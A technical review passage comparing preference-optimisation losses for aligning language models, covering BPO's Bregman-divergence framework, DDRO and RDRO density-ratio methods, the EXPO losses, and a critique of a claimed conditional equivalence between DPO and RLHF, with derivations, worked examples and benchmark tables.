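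The most common alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. If the sets are the same size and the classifier gives a point an 80% chance of coming from the numerator, the estimated ratio at that point is 4. *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) gives the conversion for sets of unequal size, in a review of earlier work by Menon and Ong. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) skips the classifier and fits the ratio directly, and so does KLIEP, which is short for Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure. *BSO* (2026) recounts that Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2012 that all of these methods minimise a Bregman divergence.

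To define that divergence, take a strictly convex function $h$ and draw its tangent at the estimated ratio $R$. The divergence is the gap between the curve and the tangent at the true ratio $R_{\text{data}}$:

$$B_h(R_{\text{data}}\,\|\,R) = h(R_{\text{data}}) - h(R) - h'(R)\,(R_{\text{data}}-R).$$

A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents and touches each one at a single point, so the gap is zero when the two ratios agree and positive otherwise. For $h(R)=(R-1)^2$, the gap is the squared difference between the ratios.

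The statistician cannot compute this gap, because $R_{\text{data}}$ is the unknown. But once the constant $h(R_{\text{data}})$ is gone, the unknown appears only in the product $h'(R)\,R_{\text{data}}$. Averaging that product over the denominator distribution is the same as averaging $h'(R)$ over the numerator distribution, since $p_{\text{de}}$ times the ratio is $p_{\text{nu}}$. What remains is a loss that needs only samples, in the form that *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) gives:

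$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}\big[h'(R)R-h(R)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}\big[h'(R)\big].$$

### From samples to preference pairs

Let $p$ be the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. Kim and colleagues define a data ratio and a model ratio:

$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad R = \left[\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]^{\beta} = e^{-m}.$$

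A model ratio below 1 means that the policy has moved towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference model. Setting the two ratios equal gives the formula for $\pi(a)/\pi(b)$ derived from DPO's loss, with no reward model or normalising sum. A policy that matches every ratio must therefore be the target.

Here the denominator distribution is the distribution of pairs as annotators judged them, with the winner first, and the numerator distribution is that of the same pairs with the loser first. Nobody has to collect a second dataset, because swapping the two answers in a judged pair produces a sample from the numerator. The swap changes the sign of the margin and so turns $R$ into $1/R$. The loss on one judged pair is

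$$\ell(m) = h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R), \qquad R=e^{-m}.$$

The unknown data ratio drops out when the terms for all the judgements are added. Suppose that ten people compare $a$ with $b$ and eight prefer $a$, and let $R$ be the model ratio with $a$ in the preferred place. Each of the eight judgements for $a$ has data ratio 2/8 and contributes $\tfrac28 h'(R)$, so together they contribute $2h'(R)$. Each of the two judgements for $b$ has data ratio 8/2 and model ratio $1/R$ and contributes $\tfrac82 h'(1/R)$, so together they contribute $8h'(1/R)$. Assigning $h'(1/R)$ to each judgement for $a$ and $h'(R)$ to each judgement for $b$ gives the same total. The term for each judgement is then $h'$ at the reciprocal of its own model ratio, which a program can compute from the usual four log-probabilities.

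Kim and colleagues prove that the average of this loss equals the Bregman divergence plus a constant, and that the target is the minimiser of that divergence for every valid $h$.

### The instances and their gradients

Substituting the classical choices of $h$ gives the following losses, with additive constants left out.

| Method | $h(R)$ | Loss in terms of $R$ | Loss in terms of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
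| Logistic (DPO) | $\tfrac12[R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)]$ | $\log(1+R)$ | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ |
| KLIEP | $R\log R-R$ | $R+\log R$ | $e^{-m}-m$ |
| LSIF | $(R-1)^2$ | $R^2-2/R$ | $e^{-2m}-2e^{m}$ |
| Basu's power | $(R^{1+\lambda}-R)/\lambda$ | $R^{\lambda+1}-\frac{\lambda+1}{\lambda}R^{-\lambda}$ | $e^{-(\lambda+1)m}-\frac{\lambda+1}{\lambda}e^{\lambda m}$ |

In the logistic row, for example, $h'(R)=\tfrac12[\log R-\log(1+R)]$. The first two terms of the loss reduce to $\tfrac12\log(1+R)$, and $-h'(1/R)$ is also $\tfrac12\log(1+R)$, so the total is $\log(1+R)$. Basu's power divergence has a shape parameter $\lambda>-1$, unrelated to the strength of the penalty. It gives LSIF at $\lambda=1$ and approaches KLIEP as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

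The average KLIEP loss has the right minimum, even though the loss on a single comparison keeps falling in a nearly straight line as the margin $m$ grows. For an 80% preference, the average loss is $0.8(e^{-m}-m)+0.2(e^{m}+m)$. Setting its derivative to zero and writing $x=e^m$ gives $x^2-3x-4=0$, whose only positive solution is $x=4$. The minimum is therefore at $m=\log 4$, which is the log-odds of the preference.

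The losses do differ in how hard they push. Kim and colleagues write the gradient on a pair as $G_h(R)$ times the gradient of $R$, where

$$G_h(R) = R\,h''(R) + \frac{h''(1/R)}{R^2}.$$

This factor is positive whenever $h$ has a positive second derivative, so all the losses push the model ratio of an observed pair downwards. For DPO the factor is $1/(1+R)$, and for Basu's family it is $(\lambda+1)(R^{\lambda}+R^{-\lambda-1})$. Training usually starts from the reference model, where $R=1$ and the factor is ½ for DPO, 2 for KLIEP and 4 for LSIF. A learning rate that suits DPO can therefore be far too high for the others.

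Kim and colleagues therefore propose the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which divides Basu's $h$ by $4(\lambda+1)$. The new gradient factor, $(R^\lambda+R^{-\lambda-1})/4$, equals DPO's at the start of training for every $\lambda$. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so the guarantee still holds. In their dialogue experiments, the unscaled losses broke down numerically at $\lambda=1.2$ and above, while training with SBA still worked at $\lambda=3$. Those runs used RMSprop, which already divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor should matter less there than in plain gradient descent.

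### Why every BPO loss recovers the target

Kim and colleagues prove their theorem through the divergence. A calculation that is not in their paper gets there through the ratio test and shows where BPO sits among the other margin losses. Since $R=e^{-m}$, a small increase in the margin changes $R$ at a rate of $-R$, and the slope of the loss is

$$\ell'(m) = -R\,G_h(R) = -\left(R^2h''(R)+\frac{h''(1/R)}{R}\right).$$

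Changing the sign of $m$ swaps $R$ and $1/R$:

$$\ell'(-m) = -\left(\frac{h''(1/R)}{R^2}+R\,h''(R)\right) = \frac{1}{R}\,\ell'(m).$$

So $\ell'(-m)/\ell'(m)=1/R=e^m$, which is the ratio test. It holds for every $h$ in the framework because the two terms of the slope change places.

The converse holds too. Every smooth, strictly decreasing margin loss that passes the test has a slope of the form $-k(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, with $k$ positive and symmetric about zero. Given such a $k$, choosing

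$$h''(R) = \frac{k}{2R(1+R)}$$

makes $h$ strictly convex and returns the loss, up to a constant. BPO is therefore the whole set of smooth, strictly decreasing margin losses that keep DPO's minimiser, under another description.

Some losses in this family were already known. The function $h(R)=\frac{1}{2(1+R)}$ yields the Savage loss minus ½. SBA at $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ is $e^{-m/2}$, the exponential loss from GPO with its margin halved. The exponential loss recovered the target at twice the stated $\beta$, and halving the margin removes that factor of two. Kim and colleagues use $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ for summarisation and for their general benchmarks.

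Differentiating the test's condition $\ell'(-m)=e^m\ell'(m)$ at $m=0$ gives $\ell''(0)=-\tfrac12\ell'(0)$ for every loss in the family. The test also implies that $\beta$ means the same thing for every BPO loss, whereas Tang and colleagues warned that its meaning differs between GPO losses. When BPO losses also have equal slopes at zero, as they do in SBA, they are nearly indistinguishable at small margins.

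The other fact is that a BPO loss must multiply DPO's gradient by the same factor at margins of 3 and −3, because $k$ is symmetric. The next table gives the size of the slope $\ell'(m)$, with the Savage loss doubled so that every slope has size ½ at a margin of 0.

| Loss | $m=-3$ | $m=0$ | $m=3$ | Multiple of DPO at ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 1 |
| Savage, doubled | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.18 |
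| SBA, λ = −½ | 2.24 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| SBA, λ = 0 (KLIEP) | 5.27 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 5.5 |
| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF) | 100.9 | 0.5 | 5.02 | 106 |

Kim and colleagues describe a larger $\lambda$ as a way to give more weight to confident pairs, by which they mean pairs with $R$ far below 1. But a loss with the guarantee that does this must also give equally inflated weight to pairs that the policy confidently gets wrong, some of which an annotator mislabelled. The Savage loss instead gives less weight to both kinds of pair.

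For LSIF, the slope also grows as the margin of a correctly ranked pair increases, whereas DPO's would shrink. Kim and colleagues report that gradients sometimes became too large when $R$ got very small, and they clip $R$ from below, at 0.01 in the dialogue runs. A pair then stops contributing once its margin exceeds 4.6. Clipping changes the loss, so if more than 99% of people prefer one answer, the best margin is 4.6 instead of the log-odds. This is a mild departure from the theorem, and it also gives pairs on which everyone agrees a finite stopping point.

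### The comparison on three criteria

Kim and colleagues score five losses on optimality (whether the minimiser is DPO's target), simplicity (no extra training overhead) and generality (a choice of several objectives). In their scoring, only BPO satisfies all three. DPO is optimal and simple but offers only one objective. The full version of f-PO is optimal and general but not simple. f-DPO and the simplified version of f-PO are simple and general but not optimal.

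Whether f-DPO satisfies all three criteria depends on which policy counts as the target. With a suitable penalty, f-DPO recovers its own target, so it would also satisfy all three if optimality meant recovering a method's own target. Kim and colleagues count it against f-DPO that the optimal policy changes with $f$, but Wang and colleagues designed the method to allow this.

The conclusion about simplified f-PO is right for most functions, but the argument for it has a gap. Kim and colleagues take the Jeffrey divergence, note that the loss equals $-\log M^{1-M}$ with $M=\sigma(m)$, and treat $M^{1-M}$ as the model's probability of the preferred answer. Maximum likelihood would then set it equal to $p$, which for an 80% preference means $M\approx0.58$. But the values for the two possible outcomes, $M^{1-M}$ and $(1-M)^M$, do not add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. The loss is actually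 minimised at $M\approx0.69$, which also differs from 0.80, so the conclusion still holds.

The comparison omits GPO, which is simple and general. Some GPO losses miss the target, but others recover it, including KLIEP's $e^{-m}-m$, which meets GPO's requirements because it is convex and has a negative slope at zero. A developer could have had all three properties by using the ratio test to search among margin losses. BPO adds a recipe that makes this search unnecessary, since any convex $h$ yields a loss that passes the test.

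It is harder to say how much this generality is worth, because every $h$ leads to the same policy under the theorem's conditions. The choice of $h$ matters only when training stops short of the minimum or the network can't represent the target, and the theorem doesn't apply in either case.

### What the theorem still needs

The theorem requires essentially the same conditions as DPO's guarantee. One is that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. Kim and colleagues defend this condition by noting that developers often sample the compared answers from the reference model. This explains why the compared answers have positive probability, but the dataset still doesn't include the other answers.

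Kim and colleagues also assume that the data cover every pair of answers, but it is enough for the comparisons to link all the answers, directly or through other answers. No choice of $h$ can make up for missing links.

Removing the unknown ratio also requires that swapping the two answers turns $R$ into $1/R$. Kim and colleagues propose using BPO with the model ratios of other methods. This works for f-DPO because its ratio also inverts under the swap, so the combined loss recovers f-DPO's target for any $h$.

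Matching probability ratios does not work in general for SimPO, which compares length-averaged log-probabilities without a reference model and subtracts a fixed offset $\gamma$ from their difference $d$. Swapping the two responses changes the ratio from $e^{\gamma-d}$ to $e^{\gamma+d}$, so the two ratios multiply to $e^{2\gamma}$ instead of 1. With $\gamma=1$ and an 80% preference, the best $d$ is 2.15 under the logistic loss and 0.97 under KLIEP, so the choice of $h$ now changes the minimiser.

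SBA at $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ happens to avoid the problem, because there the offset only multiplies the loss by a constant and the minimum stays at the log-odds, 1.39. Kim and colleagues report their best benchmark score with this setting. On another model, Mistral-7B, they blended it with the logistic loss, which moves the minimum again. In these runs they also clipped the ratio from above, at 30 or 100, so the most badly misranked pairs dropped out of training. A proof that the loss recovers the KL target therefore can't explain those scores.

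Later, *BSO* applied ratio matching to safety training, and *TokenRatio* (2026) applied it to preferences at the level of single tokens.

### Matching ratios without the Bradley-Terry model

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, use the same statistical tools and claim a stronger guarantee. They object that if the preference model is wrong, more data won't necessarily bring a policy closer to what people prefer. Their method, DDRO, doesn't assume a preference model such as Bradley-Terry. It is meant to be statistically consistent, which means that the policy converges to the true preferred distribution as the data grow.

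The data are unpaired. One set contains preferred answers, drawn from a distribution $p^+$, and the other contains rejected answers, drawn from $p^-$. The target is $p^+$ itself, so DDRO and BPO aim at different policies. The link to the reference model is an assumption that it mixes the two distributions:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = \alpha\,p^+(y\mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,p^-(y\mid x).$$

Solving this for $p^-/p^+$ gives an expression in $\pi_{\text{ref}}/p^+$ alone. DDRO replaces $p^+$ with the policy and fits the ratio by minimising a Bregman divergence. For the logistic choice of divergence and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, Kim and colleagues' loss reduces, up to constants, to $-\log u$ for a preferred answer and $-\log(2-u)$ for a rejected one, where $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

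This loss combines two maximum-likelihood fits. The first term fits $\pi$ to the preferred answers, exactly as supervised fine-tuning would. The second fits the remainder, $2\pi_{\text{ref}}-\pi$, to the rejected answers. DDRO replaces an assumption about people with the mixture assumption about the reference model. If that assumption holds, both fits are best at $\pi=p^+$. If it fails, the second term pulls the policy away from $p^+$, while plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers would still converge to $p^+$ with enough data and capacity.

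In one common case the new assumption is exactly true. When developers sample both answers in each pair from the reference model, every pair contributes one winner and one loser, so winners and losers together follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The distribution of winners is then

$$p^+(y\mid x) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\times\Pr(y\text{ beats a random answer from }\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

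The last factor is the win rate that IPO also uses. Since it cannot exceed 1, DDRO's target can at most double an answer's probability, whereas the KL target has no such limit. Consistency with $p^+$ therefore guarantees reaching a rather conservative policy. When the answers come from other models, as in many public datasets, the reference model need not be a mixture of $p^+$ and $p^-$.

Higuchi and Suzuki's main evidence against Bradley-Terry is a cycle in which people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. No assignment of rewards can reproduce it. In the simplest such cycle, with three equally likely answers and the same majority in every comparison, DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. Each answer wins equally often, so $p^+$ is also the reference model, and both methods produce the same policy. The cycle shows that Bradley-Terry can misdescribe preferences, but that alone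 does not make DPO's policy worse.

DDRO's logistic loss is also hard to train with. The term $-\log(2-u)$ becomes infinite when a rejected answer reaches twice its reference probability. In a 200-token answer, an average rise of 0.35% in each token's probability is enough to cause this. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that Higuchi and Suzuki limit the resulting gradient spikes by passing each term through a smoothing function, and that the consistency proof doesn't cover the smoothed loss. DDRO's formula also contains a KL penalty, but the implementation leaves it out of the gradient, so it has no effect on training.

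Their replacement, RDRO, fits $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of $p^-/p^+$. Under the mixture assumption this ratio can't exceed $1/\alpha$. The logistic loss is

$$(1+\alpha)\log(1+u)-\log u \ \text{ for preferred answers}, \qquad (1-\alpha)\log(1+u) \ \text{ for rejected answers}.$$

The loss is tractable, and the weight on the gradient of each answer's log-probability lies between −1 and 1. The loss raises the probability of a preferred answer until $u=1/\alpha$ and lowers it beyond that point, so $\alpha$ also controls how far the policy can move.

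Takahashi and colleagues prove that RDRO is consistent and that its error bound is much tighter than DDRO's. DDRO's bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability $p^+$ gives to any answer it can produce, which makes it useless for text. The new bound lacks that factor, but in both bounds the error is the squared difference between two probabilities. A long answer has a tiny probability under almost any policy, so this error can be close to zero even for a bad policy.

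The proof also relies on the mixture assumption. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that a single $\alpha$ may be wrong when the share of good answers varies from prompt to prompt, as it may in both of their datasets. RDRO needs the assumption only because its loss includes an average over the reference model's answers, and they reconstruct that average from the two labelled sets. Sampling answers from the reference model once, before training, would make the assumption unnecessary, though the ratio might then have no upper limit.

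Takahashi and colleagues say that BPO requires pairs and has no guarantee of statistical consistency. Both points are fair. Kim and colleagues' theorems describe the minimiser of the average loss but do not bound how far a policy fitted to a finite dataset can be from it. In discussing DDRO, Kim and colleagues had already argued in response that unpaired data cannot capture which of two particular answers people prefer, and that rejected answers play no part in defining DDRO's target.

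The experiments are inconclusive. Takahashi and colleagues trained four small models on individually labelled answers and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. After training on a dataset with one answer per prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 17.3% with RDRO and 15.7% with DDRO. On another dataset, where they could also give DPO the original pairs, Llama-3-8B scored 17.1% with RDRO and 16.0% with DPO, but Qwen-2.5-3B scored 8.8% with RDRO and 12.4% with DPO. All the methods used the same learning rate, and DPO and RDRO aim at different policies, so we cannot tell from the scores how much is due to the quality of the estimator and how much to the choice of target.

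## The view that the usual target is the wrong one

DDRO and RDRO give up the KL target because their designers doubt the Bradley-Terry model. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, accept that model but still object to the target. They think a policy should give each answer about as often as people's preferences warrant, and prove that DPO and its relatives cannot produce such a policy. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, refine the argument and propose two replacement losses called EXPO.

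### A policy that mirrors preferences

The policy they want, written $\pi_{\text{BT}}$ here and called the mirror policy, satisfies

$$p(a\succ b\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{BT}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{BT}}(a\mid x)+\pi_{\text{BT}}(b\mid x)}$$

for every pair of answers. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ 80% of the time, the mirror policy gives $a$ four times as often as $b$. Under the Bradley-Terry model exactly one policy does this, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. (The 2024 paper asked for less. It called a policy optimal if it merely put the answers in the right order, which many policies do.)

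Neither the reference model nor $\beta$ appears in the definition. Both appear in the KL target, which one can rewrite as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{BT}}(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}.$$

The two policies coincide when $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. Otherwise they agree only by accident.

### The quasi-convex family

To cover many losses at once, Hu and colleagues define a family they call quasi-convex preference optimisation. With $u_w$ and $u_l$ again the ratios of policy to reference model for the preferred and rejected answers, its members have the form

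$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi\big(\mu(u_w)-\mu(u_l),\,\beta\big)\big].$$

The function $\mu$ must be increasing. The function $\psi$ must be differentiable and quasi-convex, which means that as its input grows, it never decreases once it has started to increase. A function that only ever decreases also qualifies.

Setting $\mu=\log$ gives the margin losses, including DPO, IPO and the smooth members of GPO. Setting $\mu=f'$ and keeping the logistic curve gives f-DPO. The pairwise version of EXO also belongs to the class, since its loss on a pair has a single minimum. SquaredPO does not, because its $\mu$, $(\log u)/u$, decreases for $u>e$.

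### The demand to preserve what is already right

Suppose the reference model already matches the mirror policy on some prompts but not on others. Good training should preserve the model's behaviour on the first group and improve it on the second. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in the family is guaranteed to do both.

Their formal theorem makes four assumptions. The prompts split into a good group and a bad group, and the data for each prompt compare a single pair of answers. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. At least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability $p$.

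The proof looks at those two prompts. Averaged over many judgements, the loss on either of them depends on the policy only through the difference $d=\mu(u_a)-\mu(u_b)$:

$$p\,\psi(d,\beta)+(1-p)\,\psi(-d,\beta).$$

Since $p$ is the same for both prompts, the best $d$ is too. Improving on the bad prompt requires moving away from the reference model, so $d$ can't be zero, but preserving performance on the good prompt requires $d=0$. No single value of $d$ can therefore do both.

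In an example with $p=0.8$, $\beta=1$ and only two answers per prompt, the reference model splits evenly on the bad prompt and already gives the better answer 80% of the time on the good one. DPO multiplies the odds of the better answer by 4 on both. Its probability rises from 50% to 80% on the bad prompt, which exactly meets the mirror standard. On the good prompt it rises from 80% to 94%, because DPO in effect counts the same preference twice, once in the reference model and once in the data.

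Whether 94% is a loss of quality depends entirely on the standard. Hu and colleagues overstate their results when they write that they hold however one defines the optimal policy. If we instead call the KL target optimal, the reference model is already optimal on a two-answer prompt only if people are indifferent between the answers, so that $p=\tfrac12$. The theorem also requires a bad prompt with the same $p$, but the reference model would be optimal there too, so no dataset could satisfy the assumptions. The formal version of the theorem is stated for the mirror policy, which is the only reading on which the theorem is not vacuous.

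### The demand to move smoothly between two policies

Hu and colleagues' other demand is that, as $\beta$ varies, the minimiser should approach the mirror policy at one end of the range and the reference model at the other, and lie between them in the middle. They call this the strong interpolation criterion. The weak criterion replaces the mirror policy with one that always gives the single best answer.

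DPO meets the weak criterion if people disagree at least a little about every pair, and IPO meets it even if they don't. DPO fails the strong criterion because the exponent $1/\beta$ in the formula for the KL target grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, so even a slight lead in $\pi_{\text{BT}}$ becomes overwhelming.

Another theorem extends the failure to the whole family of margin losses. The best policy's odds on a pair are the reference model's odds times $e^{B}$, where $B$ depends on $p$ and $\beta$ but not on the reference model. The reference model's influence vanishes as $\beta$ shrinks only if $B$ becomes infinite, and then one answer gets all the probability.

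Hu and colleagues write out this proof only for $\mu=\log$, but a short argument covers any continuous, strictly increasing $\mu$. Take a prompt with two answers and a reference model that already equals the mirror policy. For the minimiser to tend to the mirror policy as $\beta$ shrinks, it must tend to this reference model, so the best $d$ must tend to zero. But the best $d$ is the same for every reference model, so the minimiser would tend to the reference model even when that model is not the mirror policy.

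Both theorems apply to BPO. Its losses depend only on the margin and fall steadily as the margin grows, so they belong to the quasi-convex family with $\mu=\log$. Kim and colleagues prove that every BPO loss recovers the optimal policy, which for them is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the policy that no loss in the family can reach is a different one, proportional to $e^{r}$. A BPO loss fails the preservation and interpolation demands because it recovers the KL target, which also fails them.

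### The two EXPO losses

A loss that meets the demands has to use the reference model in some other way than through $u_w$ and $u_l$. Start with the preference probability that a policy implies for a pair:

$$p_\pi(a\succ b) = \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)+\pi(b\mid x)}.$$

The compositional EXPO loss adds two separate terms. One is the KL divergence from the true preference probability to the implied one, averaged over pairs. Up to a constant, this is the average of $-\log p_\pi$ for whichever answer won, so it needs only the labels. The other is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which up to a constant is the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the reference model's own answers. Together they give

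$$L_{\text{comp}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is DPO's loss with $\beta=1$ and the reference model removed. The second is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers from the reference model. If both answers in every pair came from that model, the second term can reuse them, and training needs no second model in memory. If the pairs came from elsewhere, someone has to sample answers from the reference model once, before training. Hu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the second term can use unlabelled prompts.

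Their other loss is a regression. It pulls the implied preference towards a weighted average of the true preference and the one that the reference model implies, with $\beta$ now between 0 and 1:

$$\big(p_\pi - [\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}+(1-\beta)\,p]\big)^2.$$

The true $p$ is unknown, but replacing it with 1 for the answer that won changes the average only by a constant. To check this, let $s$, $\rho$ and $p$ be the three probabilities that $a$ beats $b$. When $a$ wins, the error is $s-\beta\rho-(1-\beta)$, and when $b$ wins it is $-(s-\beta\rho)$. Averaging the squares with weights $p$ and $1-p$ gives a parabola in $s$ whose minimum is at $s=\beta\rho+(1-\beta)p$, as intended. This loss uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO, so it is tractable.

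A drawback of the squared loss is that its implied preference, $p_\pi$, compares the probabilities of whole answers, which depend heavily on length. If the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of about one half, $p_\pi$ is about one in a million. The loss is almost flat there, so the pair contributes almost no gradient, however wrong the policy is. DPO avoids this because it measures each answer against the reference model, which cancels most of the effect of length. Dividing log-probabilities by length would help, but it would also change the minimiser.

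Both losses meet the preservation demand because their preference and reference parts have the same minimum on any prompt where the reference model equals the mirror policy, so no compromise is necessary at any $\beta$. Shrinking $\beta$ leaves only the preference part, whose minimum is the mirror policy. These results require a flexible policy and enough comparisons, as DPO's guarantee does.

With two answers, both losses give a weighted average of the mirror policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The compositional minimiser gives $a$ a probability of $(p+\beta\rho)/(1+\beta)$. The KL target instead multiplies the two models' odds, so it becomes more extreme when both favour the same answer.

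In 2024, Hu and colleagues set a third requirement, that a loss should not rest on a derivation that fails once early stopping, weight decay or the network's size limits training. They proved that such limits can lead DPO and RLHF to different policies, and in a simulation the gap grew with the strength of the weight decay. EXPO meets this requirement only in the sense that no link with RLHF was ever claimed for it. The same limits can also keep a trained policy from reaching the mirror policy.

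### Tests with three answers

Hu and colleagues first tested the theory where they knew the true preferences. They used one prompt with three answers, a mirror policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a reference model of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The data covered all three pairs of answers, and the policy was a table of three logits. At $\beta=0.00001$, the compositional EXPO loss converged close to the mirror policy, while DPO, IPO and f-DPO with the Jensen-Shannon penalty all put all of the probability on the first answer.

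That value of $\beta$ is a ten-thousandth of a typical one, so the KL target also needs to be examined at typical values.

| $\beta$ | First answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.397 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Mirror policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

At $\beta=1$ the target is close to the mirror policy, but only because this reference model is fairly even. At $\beta=0.1$, a common choice in practice, a 2-to-1 preference becomes 1,024 to 1, so the collapse is not limited to the extreme setting.

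The second test used two prompts. On the good prompt, the reference model and the mirror policy were both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as before. On the bad prompt, the mirror policy was (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the reference model was (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Over a broad range of $\beta$, only EXPO improved the policy on the bad prompt while preserving it on the good one.

DPO does particularly badly on the bad prompt. People are indifferent between the first and third answers, so DPO keeps the reference model's 3-to-1 ratio between them at every $\beta$. At $\beta=1$ its minimiser is (0.67, 0.11, 0.22), which is further from the mirror policy than the reference model was. A developer who trusts the reference model would call DPO's behaviour correct, because the data contain no reason to change that ratio. A developer who trusts only the preferences would say the ratio should change because people like both answers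 equally.

### Tests with language models

For a realistic test, Hu and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and with film reviews from IMDb. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, used the result as the reference model, and trained it for one epoch with each loss. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. Models trained with either EXPO loss had higher win rates than those trained with DPO or IPO on both datasets. On the dialogues, they also had higher win rates than models trained with SimPO or KTO, a method for answers labelled good or bad one at a time. Hu and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for DPO and IPO throughout and reported no search over other values.

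Both alternatives to DPO also gave somewhat more varied answers on the same dialogues. Hu and colleagues sampled 25 answers per prompt. Entropy per token was 0.033 for DPO, 0.036 for compositional EXPO and 0.035 for the regression loss, and the share of distinct word pairs was 29%, 35% and 33% respectively. The gap should have been far larger if the policies had reached their minimisers, since DPO would have come close to giving one answer to each prompt.

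A larger model, Llama-3-8B, gave these results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| EXPO (regression) | 14.6% | 20.3% |

EXPO's lead appears only after the adjustment for length. More importantly, a win rate is the wrong measure for this question because it favours always giving the single best answer. In the three-answer test, the mirror policy would beat an answer from the reference model 55% of the time, while a policy that always gave the first answer would do so 64% of the time. If EXPO wins more often than DPO, the cause is probably something about its training other than the mirroring of preferences.

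### When the target prefers the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the KL target in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The target multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer over the rejected one by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer that answer. If the reference model is sufficiently biased against the preferred answer, the product stays below 1, and the policy that RLHF and DPO both aim for gives the rejected answer more often. Suppose the reference odds are 1 to 10 and people prefer the answer 80% of the time, so the factor is $4^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ the target odds are 4/10, so the rejected answer is still more likely. The preferred answer becomes more likely when $\beta$ falls below about 0.6, and at $\beta=0.5$ the odds are 16/10.

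Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the KL target prefers the preferred answer, $y_w$, on every pair. The theorem does not hold in that form. They concede in their appendix that the step from RLHF to DPO's loss is valid whatever the sign of the log-odds. To show that the two methods still differ, they raise the margin on one pair above the target's value and observe that the loss falls, but it falls only because they count the judgements in favour of $y_w$ and leave out the 20% that went the other way. With both included, DPO's loss in the example is lowest at a margin of $\log 4$, which gives odds of exactly 0.4 and so recovers the KL target. One may still object to the target itself.

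The complaint also applies to EXPO. In the same example, if these are the only two answers, the compositional loss at $\beta=1$ gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.45, so the rejected answer is still more likely. Any method that approaches the reference model as $\beta$ grows must share that model's errors once $\beta$ is large enough.

How often this happens is harder to establish. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, Yang and colleagues find that the target ranks the rejected answer higher on 45.5% of pairs. The reference log-odds have a standard deviation of 47, while the term that the target adds to them, the reward gap divided by $\beta$, averages only 0.20. That average implies a reward gap of about 0.02, which corresponds to a preference of 50.5% in the Bradley-Terry model. The reward scores are therefore probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. A preference of 80% would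 make the term about 14, and the target would then rank the rejected answer higher on about a third of pairs if the log-odds are roughly normally distributed.

Even that figure may not indicate bad behaviour. A difference in length alone can shift the log-odds between two texts by dozens, and the probability of one exact wording is a poor guide to what a policy tends to do. For example, if a policy spreads 90% of its probability evenly over 1,000 good answers and puts the other 10% on one bad answer, the bad answer is about 111 times as likely as any single good one, even though 90% of the policy's replies are good.

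### The remedy and its guarantee

Yang and colleagues add a reward for ranking the pairs correctly to the RLHF objective: $\gamma$ times the average of $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$. Setting the derivative to zero for a single pair gives

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = m - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

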